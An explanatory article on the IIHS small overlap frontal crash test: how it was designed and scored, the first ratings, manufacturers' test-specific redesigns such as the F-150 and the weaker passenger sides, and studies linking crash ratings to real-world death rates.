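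But engineers had known about the problem for much longer. In *Severe Frontal Collisions with Partial Overlap* (1993), Planath used crash analyses to develop a test and a new car design for such collisions. In *Frontal impacts with small partial overlap* (1998), Kullgren, Ydenius and Tingvall reported that drivers were more often moderately or severely injured when less than 30 percent of the front was involved. They also pointed out that standard crash tests did not address these impacts, 14 years before IIHS introduced its small overlap ratings.

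Prasad and colleagues suggest that the 1993 test attracted little attention because regulators and rating programs around the world were adopting the 40 percent offset test. Volvo, where the 1993 test originated, kept using what it had learned. A later paper, also titled *Severe Frontal Collisions with Partial Overlap* (2013), describes tests at up to 65 km/h (40 mph) in which 20 to 40 percent of the car's front hit a rigid barrier. The findings had shaped Volvo's cars since the early 1990s, about two decades before this work could improve the cars' published ratings.

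## Controlled crashes: the small overlap test and its first results

In a laboratory, IIHS could crash different cars into the same object at the same speed, whereas no two real crashes are alike. It did this first to design the small overlap test and then, in August 2012, to rate 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. All 11 had good ratings in the moderate overlap test, but only two earned a good rating in the new test.

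### How the corner gives way

The front ends of a car's frame rails lie well inside its outer edges. According to *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test*, by Sherwood and four IIHS colleagues, this leaves about 20 percent of the width on each side without energy-absorbing structure. On a car 180 cm wide, that is a 36 cm strip with a wheel behind it.

In the small overlap test, the outer 25 percent of the car's front hits a rigid steel barrier on the driver's side. The barrier largely misses a rail that starts 20 percent of the way in, because IIHS specifies a rounded inner edge with a radius of 15 cm. On a car 180 cm wide, the overlap is 45 cm, but the barrier's flat face covers only about the outer 30 cm. The rail starts at 36 cm, where the barrier is already curving away.

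The car hits the barrier at 40 mph, as in the moderate overlap test, but this barrier has no honeycomb face to absorb energy. It pushes back the end of the bumper and reaches the front wheel. The wheel moves rearward into the front corner of the cabin: the hinge pillar (the post that carries the front door), the footwell and the rocker panel (the sill under the door). The barrier also pushes back the structure above the wheel, including the upper suspension mount. The rail deformed by less than 5 cm in most of the test crashes. In the others, collapsing structure behind the rail had pulled it backward.

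Because all the force acts on one side, the car also slides sideways, away from the barrier. In overhead film of a Ford Fusion, the car moved sideways for the first 120 milliseconds with almost no rotation. The driver keeps moving straight ahead and so drifts toward the door. Meanwhile, the collapsing structure pushes the steering wheel and its airbag toward the middle of the car, by more than 10 cm in seven of the 16 crashes. The driver's head can then slide off the airbag or miss it, and end up near the windshield pillar just as the pillar moves rearward into the cabin.

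Side airbags and seat belts may not protect a driver who misses the front airbag, according to an IIHS press release that Automotive Addicts reprinted. Manufacturers design side airbags mainly for side impacts, so in a small overlap crash the bags may not fire, may fire too late or may not reach far enough forward. Most new cars also have load limiters, which let out some seat belt under high force to protect the driver's ribs. This works if the driver is sinking into an airbag, but if the airbag has moved out of the way, the extra belt lets the driver reach something hard.

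### Choosing one barrier

Small overlap crashes happen with trees, poles and other cars, at various angles, and IIHS wanted a single barrier test to represent them. Sherwood's team ran 16 full-scale crashes at 64 km/h (40 mph) in six configurations, using the Ford Fusion, the Mitsubishi Galant and the Volvo S60. They left the S60 out of two configurations.

| What the car hit | Overlap | Models | Sideways movement | Damage to the cabin |
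|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identical car, head-on | 22% | All three | Moderate | Among the lowest |
| A different car, at 15 degrees | Set by aiming the rails' outer edges at each other | Fusion, Galant | Greatest | High |
| Rigid flat barrier, 50 mm corner radius | 20% | All three | Among the least | Generally the highest |
| Rigid flat barrier, 150 mm corner radius | 25% | All three | Moderate | High |
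| Rigid pole, 250 mm radius | 25% | Fusion, Galant | Moderate | Too little to test the cabin well |
| Deformable barrier | 20% | All three | Among the least | Among the lowest |

The two runways at the IIHS laboratory face each other and cannot be turned, so for the angled crashes the team anchored guide rails to the floor to steer each car 7.5 degrees to one side just before impact. The turn shifted the dummies in their seats despite foam blocks on both sides, so the researchers could not analyze how the dummies moved in these crashes.

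IIHS did not choose the barrier with the 50 mm corner, although it was probably the most destructive option. Cars slid sideways less against that barrier than in collisions with other cars, which made it easier for the airbag to catch the dummy's head. The deformable barrier had the same drawback and was also too gentle. It was the only configuration that produced no high injury readings, which the team defined as at least 80 percent of the reference value for injury. The pole moved the cars sideways realistically but did not put enough load on the cabin.

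The barrier with the 150 mm corner did both, and its corner is about as round as many roadside posts and trees. A crash into this barrier is still milder than an angled collision between two cars. The two angled crashes produced ten high injury readings, including the only high chest readings.

A barrier chosen this way could still favor designs that do well against it but badly against a tree or another car, and IIHS would then have replaced one narrow test with another. The S60, however, had the least intrusion in every region of the cabin in all four configurations in which the team crashed it. It also had the best head-to-airbag contact overall and no high injury readings. If a car's results in different configurations were unrelated, the chance of the same car coming first all four times would be 1 in 27. The researchers concluded that design features that work in one small overlap test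 should help across the range of real small overlap crashes.

That is encouraging, but it rests on three car models, and the team didn't put the S60 through the angled crash, which was the hardest on the dummy. The S60 was also the newest design. The team used the 2011–2012 version, while the Galant dated from 2004 and the Fusion from 2007, so the S60 may have done better for reasons unrelated to its front corners. The other two cars were harder to rank because they had similar intrusion in the upper and lower cabin, and neither consistently did better on steering wheel movement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the test can identify a very strong car than that it can rank two ordinary ones.

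Another problem was that the dummy did not reproduce the head injuries seen in real small overlap crashes, where the head was the second most frequently injured part of the body. Its head never hit anything in the 16 crashes, and no head or neck reading was high. Dummies do not move as far forward as people do. A newer dummy called THOR moves more like a human, but an earlier IIHS study had found no significant difference between the two dummies in small overlap tests, so replacing the dummy would probably not have solved this. The leg readings were more realistic. Of the 17 high readings for the legs and feet, 14 were on the left, the same side as most of the leg injuries in the crash files.

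### Scoring more than the sensors record

Because the dummy's sensors would miss some of the danger, IIHS gave a lot of weight to other evidence. Under IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2012), a car gets a grade for each of six components. Each grade below good adds demerits. A car with up to 3 demerits is rated good overall, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 19 marginal, and 20 or more poor. The last two columns of the table apply this scheme to the component grades of two cars, taken from IIHS's *2013 Audi A4* and *2013 Volvo S60*.

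| Component | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Audi A4 | Volvo S60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Head and neck | 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Chest | 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Thigh and hip | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Leg and foot | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraints and dummy movement | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 30 (poor) | 2 (good) |

IIHS measures intrusion at ten places, divides them into an upper and a lower region, and bases the structural grade on the worse region.

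Evaluators assign a separate set of demerits for the restraint grade, mostly from film. A car gets one demerit if the dummy's head slides partly off the front airbag, and two if the head goes into the gap between airbag and door with little or no restraint. A side airbag that fires but does not reach far enough forward adds one demerit, and a missing side airbag adds two. The car gets one demerit if the steering wheel moves sideways more than 10 cm, and another if it moves more than 15 cm. The grade is poor if the car has six or more demerits or if a door opens. The Audi's steering column moved 18 cm and its driver's door opened. The S60 lost its top grade for restraints because the dummy's head slid off a narrow front airbag into a space that the side curtain did not cover.

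A car with poor grades for structure and restraints already has 20 demerits, so it can get a poor overall rating without any bad readings from the dummy. A manufacturer could reasonably object that such a rating reflects IIHS's judgment rather than measured harm. The argument for the scheme is that people with serious upper-body injuries were repeatedly found in real cars with the same pattern of damage. In several of the rating tests, the dummy's head barely missed a part of the car that was moving into the cabin. A taller driver, or one leaning slightly to the left, might have hit it.

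The choice greatly affected the first results, because all 11 cars earned good grades for the head, neck and chest. They differed only in their grades for structure, restraints and the legs.

### The first 11 cars

IIHS started with luxury and near-luxury cars because they usually get new safety features first. All were 2012 models.

| Small overlap rating | Cars |
|---|---|
| Good (2) | Acura TL, Volvo S60 |
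| Acceptable (1) | Infiniti G |
| Marginal (4) | Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC |
| Poor (4) | Audi A4, Lexus ES 350, Lexus IS 250/350, Mercedes-Benz C-Class |

Jensen (2012) reported in *Frontal Crash Test Results Dull the Gleam of Some Midsize Luxury Sedans* that all 11 cars had already earned a good rating in the moderate overlap test. NHTSA was studying small overlap crashes at the time but had no formal test for them.

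The cars failed in different ways. The Volkswagen's door came off its hinges, which IIHS had never seen in a test. The Lincoln's steering column moved so far to the right that the dummy missed the front airbag completely. In the Lexus IS, the footwell collapsed and trapped the dummy's left foot. In the BMW, the Mercedes and the Volkswagen, the shoulder belt let out too much webbing. Only six of the 11 side curtain airbags fired, and four of those did not reach far enough forward. Results varied even within one manufacturer, with one of the two Acuras rated good and the other marginal.

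IIHS publishes measurements from both tests for each model, so the same design can be compared across the two. The table shows how far the driver's footrest moved and the head injury criterion (HIC) for three of the cars, including the Lexus IS, for which IIHS recorded some of the deepest intrusion.

| Car | Footrest, moderate overlap | Footrest, small overlap | HIC, moderate overlap | HIC, small overlap |
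|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo S60 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 329 | 86 |
| Audi A4 | 1 cm | 26 and 29 cm | 164 | 89 |
| Lexus IS | 10 cm | 42 cm | 308 | 190 |

The Audi's footrest moved exactly as far as the Volvo's in the moderate overlap test, but more than five times as far in the small overlap test. A buyer who looked past the one-word ratings and compared the footrest measurements from the moderate overlap test would still have had no warning of this difference. The manufacturers had run the moderate overlap tests of both cars themselves, under the arrangement that lets them submit results to IIHS.

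All three cars, however, had lower HIC readings in the small overlap test, which by that number alone would look like the gentler crash. The readings were low because the dummies' heads had little or no hard contact with anything, which is why IIHS could not rely on the dummy.

The Audi has two small overlap figures because IIHS crashed it twice. A mistake in preparing the first car had kept its airbags from firing. The two runs differed by 3 cm at the footrest and 8 cm at the lower instrument panel, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary for the same model. A gap of that size between two models may be only variation between runs, but the Audi and the Volvo differed by at least 21 cm at the footrest.

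Mercedes disputed its rating, noting that the C-Class held IIHS's Top Safety Pick award and calling the crash unusually severe and uncommon, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Bad Crash Test results for Luxury Cars* (2012). IIHS partly agreed. Its president, Adrian Lund, described the crashes as severe and told Jensen that the resulting deaths and serious injuries were "a very small proportion of all the crashes that occur." That proportion is a weak argument against the test, because most crashes injure nobody badly. IIHS had put small overlap crashes at 24 percent of serious injuries in cars with good ratings. Mercedes was planning to change the C-Class's airbags anyway, according to IIHS.

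Lund thought that most manufacturers designed cars to do very well in the moderate overlap and full-width tests, and that nobody had dealt with small overlap. The results fit that account, since 11 cars that did equally well in a familiar test got very different results when the barrier was moved. But they don't show that the older tests made cars worse in small overlap crashes. To show that, IIHS would have needed small overlap results for cars designed before 1995, which may well have done even worse. A small overlap crash is also harder on any car, because there is so little structure between the impact and the cabin. Still, the TL and the S60 showed that the crash was not too severe for the engineering of 2012.

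### How much a rating tells a buyer

Information theory offers a way to put a number on what the new test added. The information in a rating, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of cars with grade *i*. It measures how much uncertainty a buyer gets rid of, on average, by learning a car's grade. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With four grades the maximum is 2 bits, which requires a quarter of the cars in each grade.

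For these 11 cars, the moderate overlap rating carried 0 bits. Every car had the same grade, so a buyer choosing among them learned nothing from it. The small overlap rating carried

$$H = \tfrac{2}{11}\log_2\tfrac{11}{2} + \tfrac{1}{11}\log_2 11 + 2\times\tfrac{4}{11}\log_2\tfrac{11}{4} \approx 0.45 + 0.31 + 1.06 = 1.82$$

bits, or about 91 percent of the maximum. If a buyer picked two of the 11 at random, there was a 76 percent chance that their small overlap ratings would differ, close to the 78 percent for structural grades when the moderate overlap test was new in 1995. The original side test, once 99 percent of vehicles had good ratings and the rest were acceptable, carried about 0.08 bits.

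The number of bits doesn't show whether a rating is useful. If IIHS had assigned the four grades at random, the ratings would have carried nearly 2 bits and been worthless. A spread of grades helps buyers only if cars with better grades protect people better, and laboratory crashes alone can't establish that. The 0 bits also apply only to this group of cars. The moderate overlap rating still distinguished a new sedan from an old one with a poor rating, and it still gave manufacturers a reason not to let the cabin get weaker.

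### Volvo's head start

Volvo had been running similar small overlap tests since the late 1980s, according to Volvo Cars' *New crash test aims to drive improvements in frontal collisions* (2012), though no rating program required them. *Severe Frontal Collisions with Partial Overlap*, by Volvo's engineers, dates their standard test method to the early 1990s. But the first car with a structure designed for such crashes, the Volvo 850, came out in 1991, so the work must have started earlier.

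On each side, the engineers ran several front beams along the outline of the wheel housing instead of relying on one. The upper beams absorb energy and pass the remaining force through the windshield pillars into the roof, body and doors. A cross member ties the lower beams together, and the arrangement helps keep the front wheel out of the cabin. The 2012 S60 had reinforced upper rails and a steel cross member below the instrument panel, and IIHS judged its structure the best of the 11.

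Volvo learned about the problem from its own crash records, which Jakobsson and Broberg describe in *Designing for Equal Occupant Protection*. Since 1970 the company has collected data on crashes of its cars in Sweden, and by 2021 the database covered 50,950 cars. An insurer reports every crash whose repair cost exceeds a threshold, whether or not anyone was hurt. Volvo can therefore calculate the risk of injury per crash, which IIHS could not do from its case files. Volvo's engineers use the findings to set test methods and design requirements, then check data from later crashes to see whether the changes worked.

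Jakobsson and Broberg, who both work for Volvo, report that the risk of moderate or worse foot, ankle and leg injuries was about 60 percent lower in cars with the protection Volvo introduced against such injuries in the 1990s. That protection included changes to the pedals as well as measures against intrusion, so the lower risk can't be attributed to a stronger corner alone.

Volvo's history also affects how far the S60's results generalize. The car's designers had worked from about four decades of crash data and from their own tests at overlaps between 20 and 40 percent, so it is not surprising that it did well against several barriers. A manufacturer that started in 2012 could have designed only for the published test, which used one barrier, one overlap and one side of the car. David Champion, who directed auto testing at Consumer Reports, predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *Many cars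 flunk new type of crash test* that it would take five to ten years before every manufacturer worked out how to do well.

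## Redesigned cars and the side that was not tested

According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had modified the structure of 97 vehicles for the small overlap test by June 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. IIHS also ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating.

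### Three ways to protect the corner

*Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) examined 36 models that manufacturers had redesigned for the test, and compared eight models before and after redesign. It found three strategies, which many manufacturers combined.

The most common change was to strengthen the cabin, which every redesign did to some extent. IIHS's *Safety gains ground* (2014) reports that manufacturers had reinforced at least one part of the door frame on nearly every vehicle.

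Some manufacturers gave the crash force another path into the car by reinforcing the side frame (a beam under the fender) and tying it into the main frame rail. The beam absorbs some of the energy that would otherwise go straight into the wheel, suspension and firewall.

About a third of the redesigns added engagement structures, parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways so that it glances off and keeps some of its forward speed. A longer bumper can help do this.

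Intrusion fell by 6 to 45 cm in the eight models, and it fell most in those with the most changes. Half of the vehicles with the lowest intrusion among the 36 used elements of all three strategies. The Honda CR-V, for example, had earned a marginal rating in 2012, with more than a foot of intrusion. For 2015, Honda strengthened the door frame and tied a reinforced side frame into the rail, which cut the maximum intrusion to 5 inches and earned the car a good rating.

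Mueller and colleagues describe the added weight as modest. But Porsche engineers said they had added 110 pounds to the Cayenne SUV for this one test, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*.

### Less intrusion, more injury risk

A stronger cabin can be harder on the people inside it, because a car that crushes less has to stop in a shorter distance. If a car slows steadily from speed *v* to a stop over a distance *d*, its deceleration in multiples of gravity is

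$$a = \frac{v^2}{2gd}$$

where *g* is 9.8 m/s². At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), stopping over 1.5 m takes about 10.9 g. If reinforcement cuts the distance by 30 cm, the figure rises to about 13.6 g, a quarter more. Real cars don't slow steadily, and in a small overlap crash they may not stop at the barrier at all, but Mueller and colleagues did measure higher accelerations and larger changes in speed in cars with heavily reinforced cabins.

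Cars that glanced off the barrier had the opposite problem. Their speed changed less, but the dummy moved farther toward the door, where its head was more likely to miss the front airbag. Both kinds of redesign therefore often need new seat belts or airbags as well. On the Prius v, one of the worst performers in 2012, Toyota lengthened the side curtain airbag when it strengthened the structure, and the 2015 model did well in both respects.

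In three cases, however, the changes to the restraints did not make up for the new movement of the car, and the risk of injury was higher than in the original test. The overall rating could still improve despite the higher risk. Under the 2012 scoring scheme, a car whose structural grade rises from poor to good loses 10 demerits, while a fall from good to marginal for the thigh and hip adds only 6.

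These measurements come from the same test the manufacturers were designing for. A part that pushes a car off a rigid barrier might work less well against an oncoming car whose front crumples, and the before-and-after comparisons can't show whether it does.

### Two versions of one pickup

The 2015 Ford F-150 provided some of the clearest evidence of test-specific design, meaning a change that improves the result in the published test but not in close variants of it. IIHS usually tests only the best-selling body style, which for this pickup was the crew cab, with four full doors. According to Autos.ca, the trade publication Automotive News revealed that Ford had given the crew cab extra structural parts to improve its small overlap result. IIHS then decided to also crash the extended cab, which has smaller rear doors.

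The crew cab earned good ratings for every component of the test, but the extended cab earned a marginal rating overall and a poor one for structure (IIHS, 2015). The extended cab's footwell and pedals moved 10 to 13 inches toward the dummy, and the dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the instrument panel. Both versions had good ratings in IIHS's four other crashworthiness evaluations and five stars from NCAP for front and side crashes, so buyers could not have learned of the difference from those ratings.

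Ford said the F-150 program was well under way when IIHS introduced the test. According to Ausick (2015), in *Ford Responds To F-150 Safety Test Concerns*, it had dealt first with the version that made up 83 percent of the model's retail sales and would change the others for 2016. It also wanted to be sure that the changes did not worsen the pickup's results in other crash tests. That order is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Ford sold the other versions without telling buyers about the difference. Ford had also told reporters that it optimized each cab partly to "achieve public domain ratings", which is close to what its critics suspected.

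For 2016, Ford gave the extended cab "wheel blockers" like those on the crew cab's frame, according to IIHS's *2016 Ford F-150*. Ford also reinforced the hinge pillar and rocker panel, and the rating rose from marginal to good, as Consumer Reports noted. IIHS had crashed the same body style on the same side with and without these parts, so it is hard to attribute the difference to anything else. The parts probably protect people in real corner crashes too, but Ford had left them off the version it did not expect IIHS to test.

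After this, IIHS began testing the two most popular body styles of each large pickup, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Status Report*.

### Seven small SUVs, hit on the other side

IIHS always put the barrier on the driver's side, so a manufacturer could also save effort by strengthening only that side. Mays (2015), in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, asked the major automakers whether they had done this. Honda said its cars protected the driver and passenger equally. A Toyota spokeswoman called the information proprietary, and GM, Nissan and Ford did not reply. IIHS engineers had already seen extra parts on only the driver's side so often that they planned more tests.

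The researchers gave the seven passenger-side tests provisional ratings because IIHS had no official passenger-side rating yet. Before each crash, they removed the bumper cover and other outer parts to see whether the car's two sides looked alike.

| SUV | Appearance | Passenger-side structure compared with driver side | Passenger-side rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Symmetrical | Slightly worse | Good |
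| 2015 Buick Encore | Symmetrical | Almost identical | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Symmetrical | Slightly more intrusion | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Symmetrical | Substantially more intrusion | Acceptable |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Symmetrical | Substantially more intrusion | Marginal |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Asymmetrical | 10 inches more intrusion; hinge pillar tore off | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Asymmetrical | 13 inches more intrusion; door opened | Poor |

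Toyota redesigned the RAV4 for 2013, and at first it rated poor in the small overlap test on the driver's side too, according to Cars.com's *IIHS: 2013 Toyota RAV4 Poor in Small Overlap Test*. IIHS's *Small overlap front* records that Toyota then modified the front end and cabin of vehicles built after November 2014, and the driver-side rating rose to good. Jalopnik describes a photograph of the modified car in which a piece of structure connects the left end of the bumper to the frame rail. The right end seems to have no such piece.

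However, looking under the bumper cover did not reveal every weak side. The Forester and CX-5 looked the same on both sides but had much more intrusion on the right. From the crash results and what manufacturers usually change, IIHS infers that the manufacturers probably used a different material, or metal a few millimeters thicker, on the driver's side only.

The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but its rating was lower because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags, where it could have hit the dashboard. The seven ratings therefore don't all reflect a weaker structure on one side. Even so, Mueller and Nolan (2016) concluded in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS small overlap tests* that greater intrusion on the right was the main reason for the differences. Some passenger dummies also recorded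 higher forces on the outer leg than driver dummies had in the driver-side tests.

### Chance, anatomy or design

Some ratings would probably have dropped even if all seven SUVs had been symmetrical. IIHS chose them because their driver-side ratings were good, the highest grade, so random variation between two crashes could lower a rating but not raise it. IIHS accepts that the differences in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation.

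The intrusion measurements are a better guide, because they can go up or down. Intrusion differed by 33 cm between the RAV4's two sides and by 25 cm between the Rogue's, far more than the 3 to 8 cm difference between IIHS's two tests of the Audi A4.

But 33 cm may overstate how much weaker the RAV4's right side was. The 2015 Kia Sedona minivan did badly in its first small overlap test because the driver's door opened, which made the crush much worse. IIHS had unlocked the doors, as it did for any vehicle whose owner could turn off automatic locking. After Kia made the locking permanent, IIHS repeated the test with the doors locked, and the Sedona earned a good rating. The RAV4's passenger door also opened, so a moderate weakness may have turned into a large collapse, though a passenger in a similar crash would still have faced that collapse.

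Cars also differ naturally between left and right. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. The passenger's footwell lacks them, and the CR-V and Tucson had their highest passenger-side intrusion there. This explanation fits small differences well, but it cannot account for the extra bumper structure on the RAV4. A small SUV's two sides can also hold up almost equally, as the Encore's did.

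IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. A car always has a driver but often has no front passenger, so a manufacturer with limited time could protect more people by starting there. Meier (2016), in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, quotes Toyota as saying that it had improved the driver's side immediately rather than wait to re-engineer both. Toyota also said it had strengthened both sides of cars on its new platform, beginning with the 2016 Prius. The Tucson supports this account, since it was the newest design of the seven and replaced a model with a poor driver-side rating.

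The Encore and the CR-V weaken the case for a one-sided fix. According to Mays, both improved through structural changes made without a full redesign, yet neither had much more intrusion on the right than on the left. Honda's claim of equal protection was fairly close to true for the CR-V. A quick fix could evidently cover both sides, though this may have been easier on some cars than on others.

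A change can be both a sensible quick fix and test-specific design, because the first term describes the reason for the change and the second describes its effect. Both seem to be true of the RAV4. Toyota had a defensible reason for starting on the driver's side, and the passenger still got much less protection than the car's good rating might suggest. It is harder to tell whether manufacturers would eventually have strengthened the passenger's side if IIHS had never tested it. IIHS reported that more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, but that figure covers frontal crashes of every type, so it doesn't show how many a stronger right corner would have saved.

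The mirrored tests used the same barrier shape, speed and overlap as the originals. They show that some improvements were not made on the passenger side, but not whether the stronger driver's side would also do well against a tree or at a different overlap. Similarly, when developers train an AI model on cases resembling a test, its results on that test may not show how well it would handle different cases.

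### A test that other countries ran on the right

IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of two of the SUVs, the symmetrical-looking CR-V and the asymmetrical RAV4. Both results were close to those on the driver's side, and both would have earned a good rating.

The RAV4's passenger side did well when the barrier covered 40 percent of the car's front and very badly when it covered 25 percent. No organization was testing the passenger side in the 25 percent crash.

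Mueller explains that manufacturers design many models for sale around the world. In countries where the driver sits on the right, testers run the moderate overlap test on the right side of the car, so a manufacturer that wants good ratings everywhere has to make both sides strong enough. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and only on the left, so manufacturers lacked the same incentive to protect both sides.

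This explanation is plausible, but two cars aren't enough to establish it. A moderate overlap barrier hits a frame rail, and cars already need a strong rail on each side for full-width crashes, so the RAV4 might have done well on the right even if Toyota had never sold it in a country with right-hand drive. Testing a car sold only where drivers sit on the left would have separated the effect of foreign ratings from the effect of having two rails.

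### The passenger-side rating

According to Mays, IIHS considered choosing the side at random, as it already did in its roof-strength test. A manufacturer that reinforced only one side would then have had an even chance of being caught. IIHS instead added a separate passenger-side rating. Its *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version VI)* (2017) covers both sides, at the same speed and overlap as before. The passenger-side test adds a second dummy in the front passenger seat.

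The first official results, in October 2017, covered 13 midsize cars, all with good driver-side ratings. A car now needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's top award for 2018, Top Safety Pick+ (IIHS, *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side*, 2017). The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* lists the cars by rating.

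| Passenger-side rating | Midsize cars |
|---|---|
| Good (10) | Ford Fusion, Honda Accord, Hyundai Sonata, Lincoln MKZ, Mazda 6, Nissan Altima, Nissan Maxima, Subaru Legacy, Subaru Outback, Toyota Camry |
| Acceptable (1) | Volkswagen Jetta |
| Marginal (2) | Chevrolet Malibu, Volkswagen Passat |

IIHS gives one rating to models that share a structure. Counted this way, its earlier group had nine small SUVs, and two of them (22 percent) were rated good, compared with 77 percent of the midsize cars. No midsize car had a marginal or poor structural grade. The most common problem was inconsistent airbag protection, which IIHS found in five cars. In the Malibu and the Passat, the passenger dummy's head slid off the front airbag and hit the dashboard.

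The two sides still differed. The Mazda 6 had 9 inches of intrusion on the passenger side and 5 on the driver side, and the Passat had 7 and 4. The Mazda still earned a good overall rating because its belts and airbags worked well and the dummies showed no sign of likely injury. These gaps of 4 and 3 inches were also much smaller than the 10- and 13-inch gaps IIHS had measured in the Rogue and the RAV4.

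Other groups of vehicles did less well once IIHS started rating them. Fortune (2018) reported poor passenger-side ratings for two midsize SUVs, the Ford Explorer and the Jeep Grand Cherokee. The Explorer's driver side was also weak, with a marginal rating. Of the 11 crew cab pickups that IIHS had rated by March 2019, five were marginal and the Toyota Tundra was poor, according to Automotive World. IIHS now gives each vehicle a single small overlap rating, which is the lower of its driver-side and passenger-side ratings, according to IIHS's *2026 Toyota RAV4 Plug-In Hybrid*.

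Mueller thought the midsize cars had done better partly because some manufacturers had noticed the 2016 study, in which IIHS said it might add a passenger-side test to its award criteria. She pointed to improved passenger airbags that appeared to be designed for both the new test and an angled crash test the government was considering. The first official ratings came sixteen months after the study, which is little time to redesign a car. But Ford had added parts to the F-150's extended cab within about a year, so some manufacturers could have made structural changes too. The midsize cars were also newer than the SUVs and of a different type, and IIHS had not crashed earlier versions of them on the passenger side, so some may have had equally strong corners before anyone announced a test.

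## Death and injury statistics: do better ratings mean safer cars?

By 2017, most midsize cars did well in IIHS crash tests of either front corner. If doing well in tests means better protection in real crashes, drivers of better-rated cars should die less often, and most studies find that they do. In frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated good in the small overlap test were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Studies of other tests have found larger differences, and a few have found none.

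### Separating the car from its driver

Death rates by model depend heavily on who drives each model. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, an NHTSA report (Kahane, 1994), lists rates for cars of model years 1985 to 1987. The Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered vehicles, and the Volvo 740/760 had 60. Crashworthiness can't explain a difference of almost nine to one. Adjusting for car size and drivers' age and sex helps only partly. The Chevrolet Nova was essentially a Toyota Corolla with a different badge, yet its adjusted death rate was 36 percent higher.

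Kahane avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both cars are in the same crash, so once they collide, it hardly matters which driver was speeding. The cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex still matter a lot. If 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars collided with 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, Kahane's formulas would predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women. Kahane therefore compared the actual number of driver deaths with the number that weight, age and sex would predict.

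The sample was 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had run an NCAP test on both models or close equivalents. In 125 of them, the driver dummy's chest acceleration had been above 56 g in one car's test and no higher than 56 g in the other's. In the cars with the worse chest scores, 80 drivers died, compared with a predicted 68.2. In the cars with the better scores, 74 died, compared with a predicted 77.6. The reduction in risk was therefore

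$$1 - \frac{74/80}{77.6/68.2} \approx 0.19$$

or 19 percent. Dividing the cars by head injury score gave 14 percent, and a composite of the head, chest and leg scores gave 26 percent. Kahane's overall estimate was 15 to 25 percent.

Some of these figures are probably a little high. Kahane chose the 56 g cutoff because it gave the biggest reduction in a sample of about that size, and fitted the weights in the composite score to the same set of deaths. But every cutoff the report describes gave a significant difference. The force on the dummy's thighs predicted deaths about as well as chest acceleration did, although leg injuries alone rarely kill. Kahane's partial explanation is that well-designed cars tend to score well on everything, which would mean that a score can predict deaths without measuring what causes them.

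Kahane found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptional scores and cars with average ones. GAO's *Reliability and Validity of DOT Crash Tests* (1995) reached a similar result using death rates per registered vehicle. It divided the tested vehicles into five equal groups by NCAP score. The worst-scoring group had a significantly higher death rate than the rest, but the other four did not differ significantly from one another.

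Random variation between tests may be part of the reason. GAO compared NHTSA's results with manufacturers' own tests of the same models under essentially the same procedure. The ratings differed by one star in 32 percent of the pairs and by two or more in 8 percent. That much variation could easily hide a real difference between two middling cars.

Harless and Hoffer, two economists at Virginia Commonwealth University, controlled for drivers in another way. In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, they compared vehicles from the same line that had different test results, reasoning that a model attracts similar drivers before and after a redesign. The study covered model years 1987 to 2001 (VCU, 2007). The government's frontal ratings predicted driver deaths in cars but not in trucks. The economists urged caution about their results for IIHS ratings because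 they had few vehicle lines to compare.

Harless and Hoffer also noticed that earlier studies generally found that laboratory test results predicted real risk when the crashes studied closely resembled the test. Studies of other crashes found weak or inconsistent links, or none.

### The offset and side tests

In *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, Farmer (2005) found that in head-on crashes between rated vehicles, a driver's odds of dying were about 74 percent lower in a vehicle rated good in the moderate overlap test than in one rated poor, with a wide confidence interval of 28 to 91 percent. When Farmer included all fatal two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles, regardless of where each vehicle was hit, the difference shrank to 34 percent and was no longer statistically significant. According to Schumacher and colleagues, the confidence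 interval for this smaller difference ran from 65 percent lower odds to 22 percent higher.

In Europe, *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) also compared cars that had hit each other. For severe and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than cars with two stars or no Euro NCAP score. There was no significant difference for minor injuries. Buyers choose between individual models, and Lie and Tingvall warned that the link might be weaker at that level.

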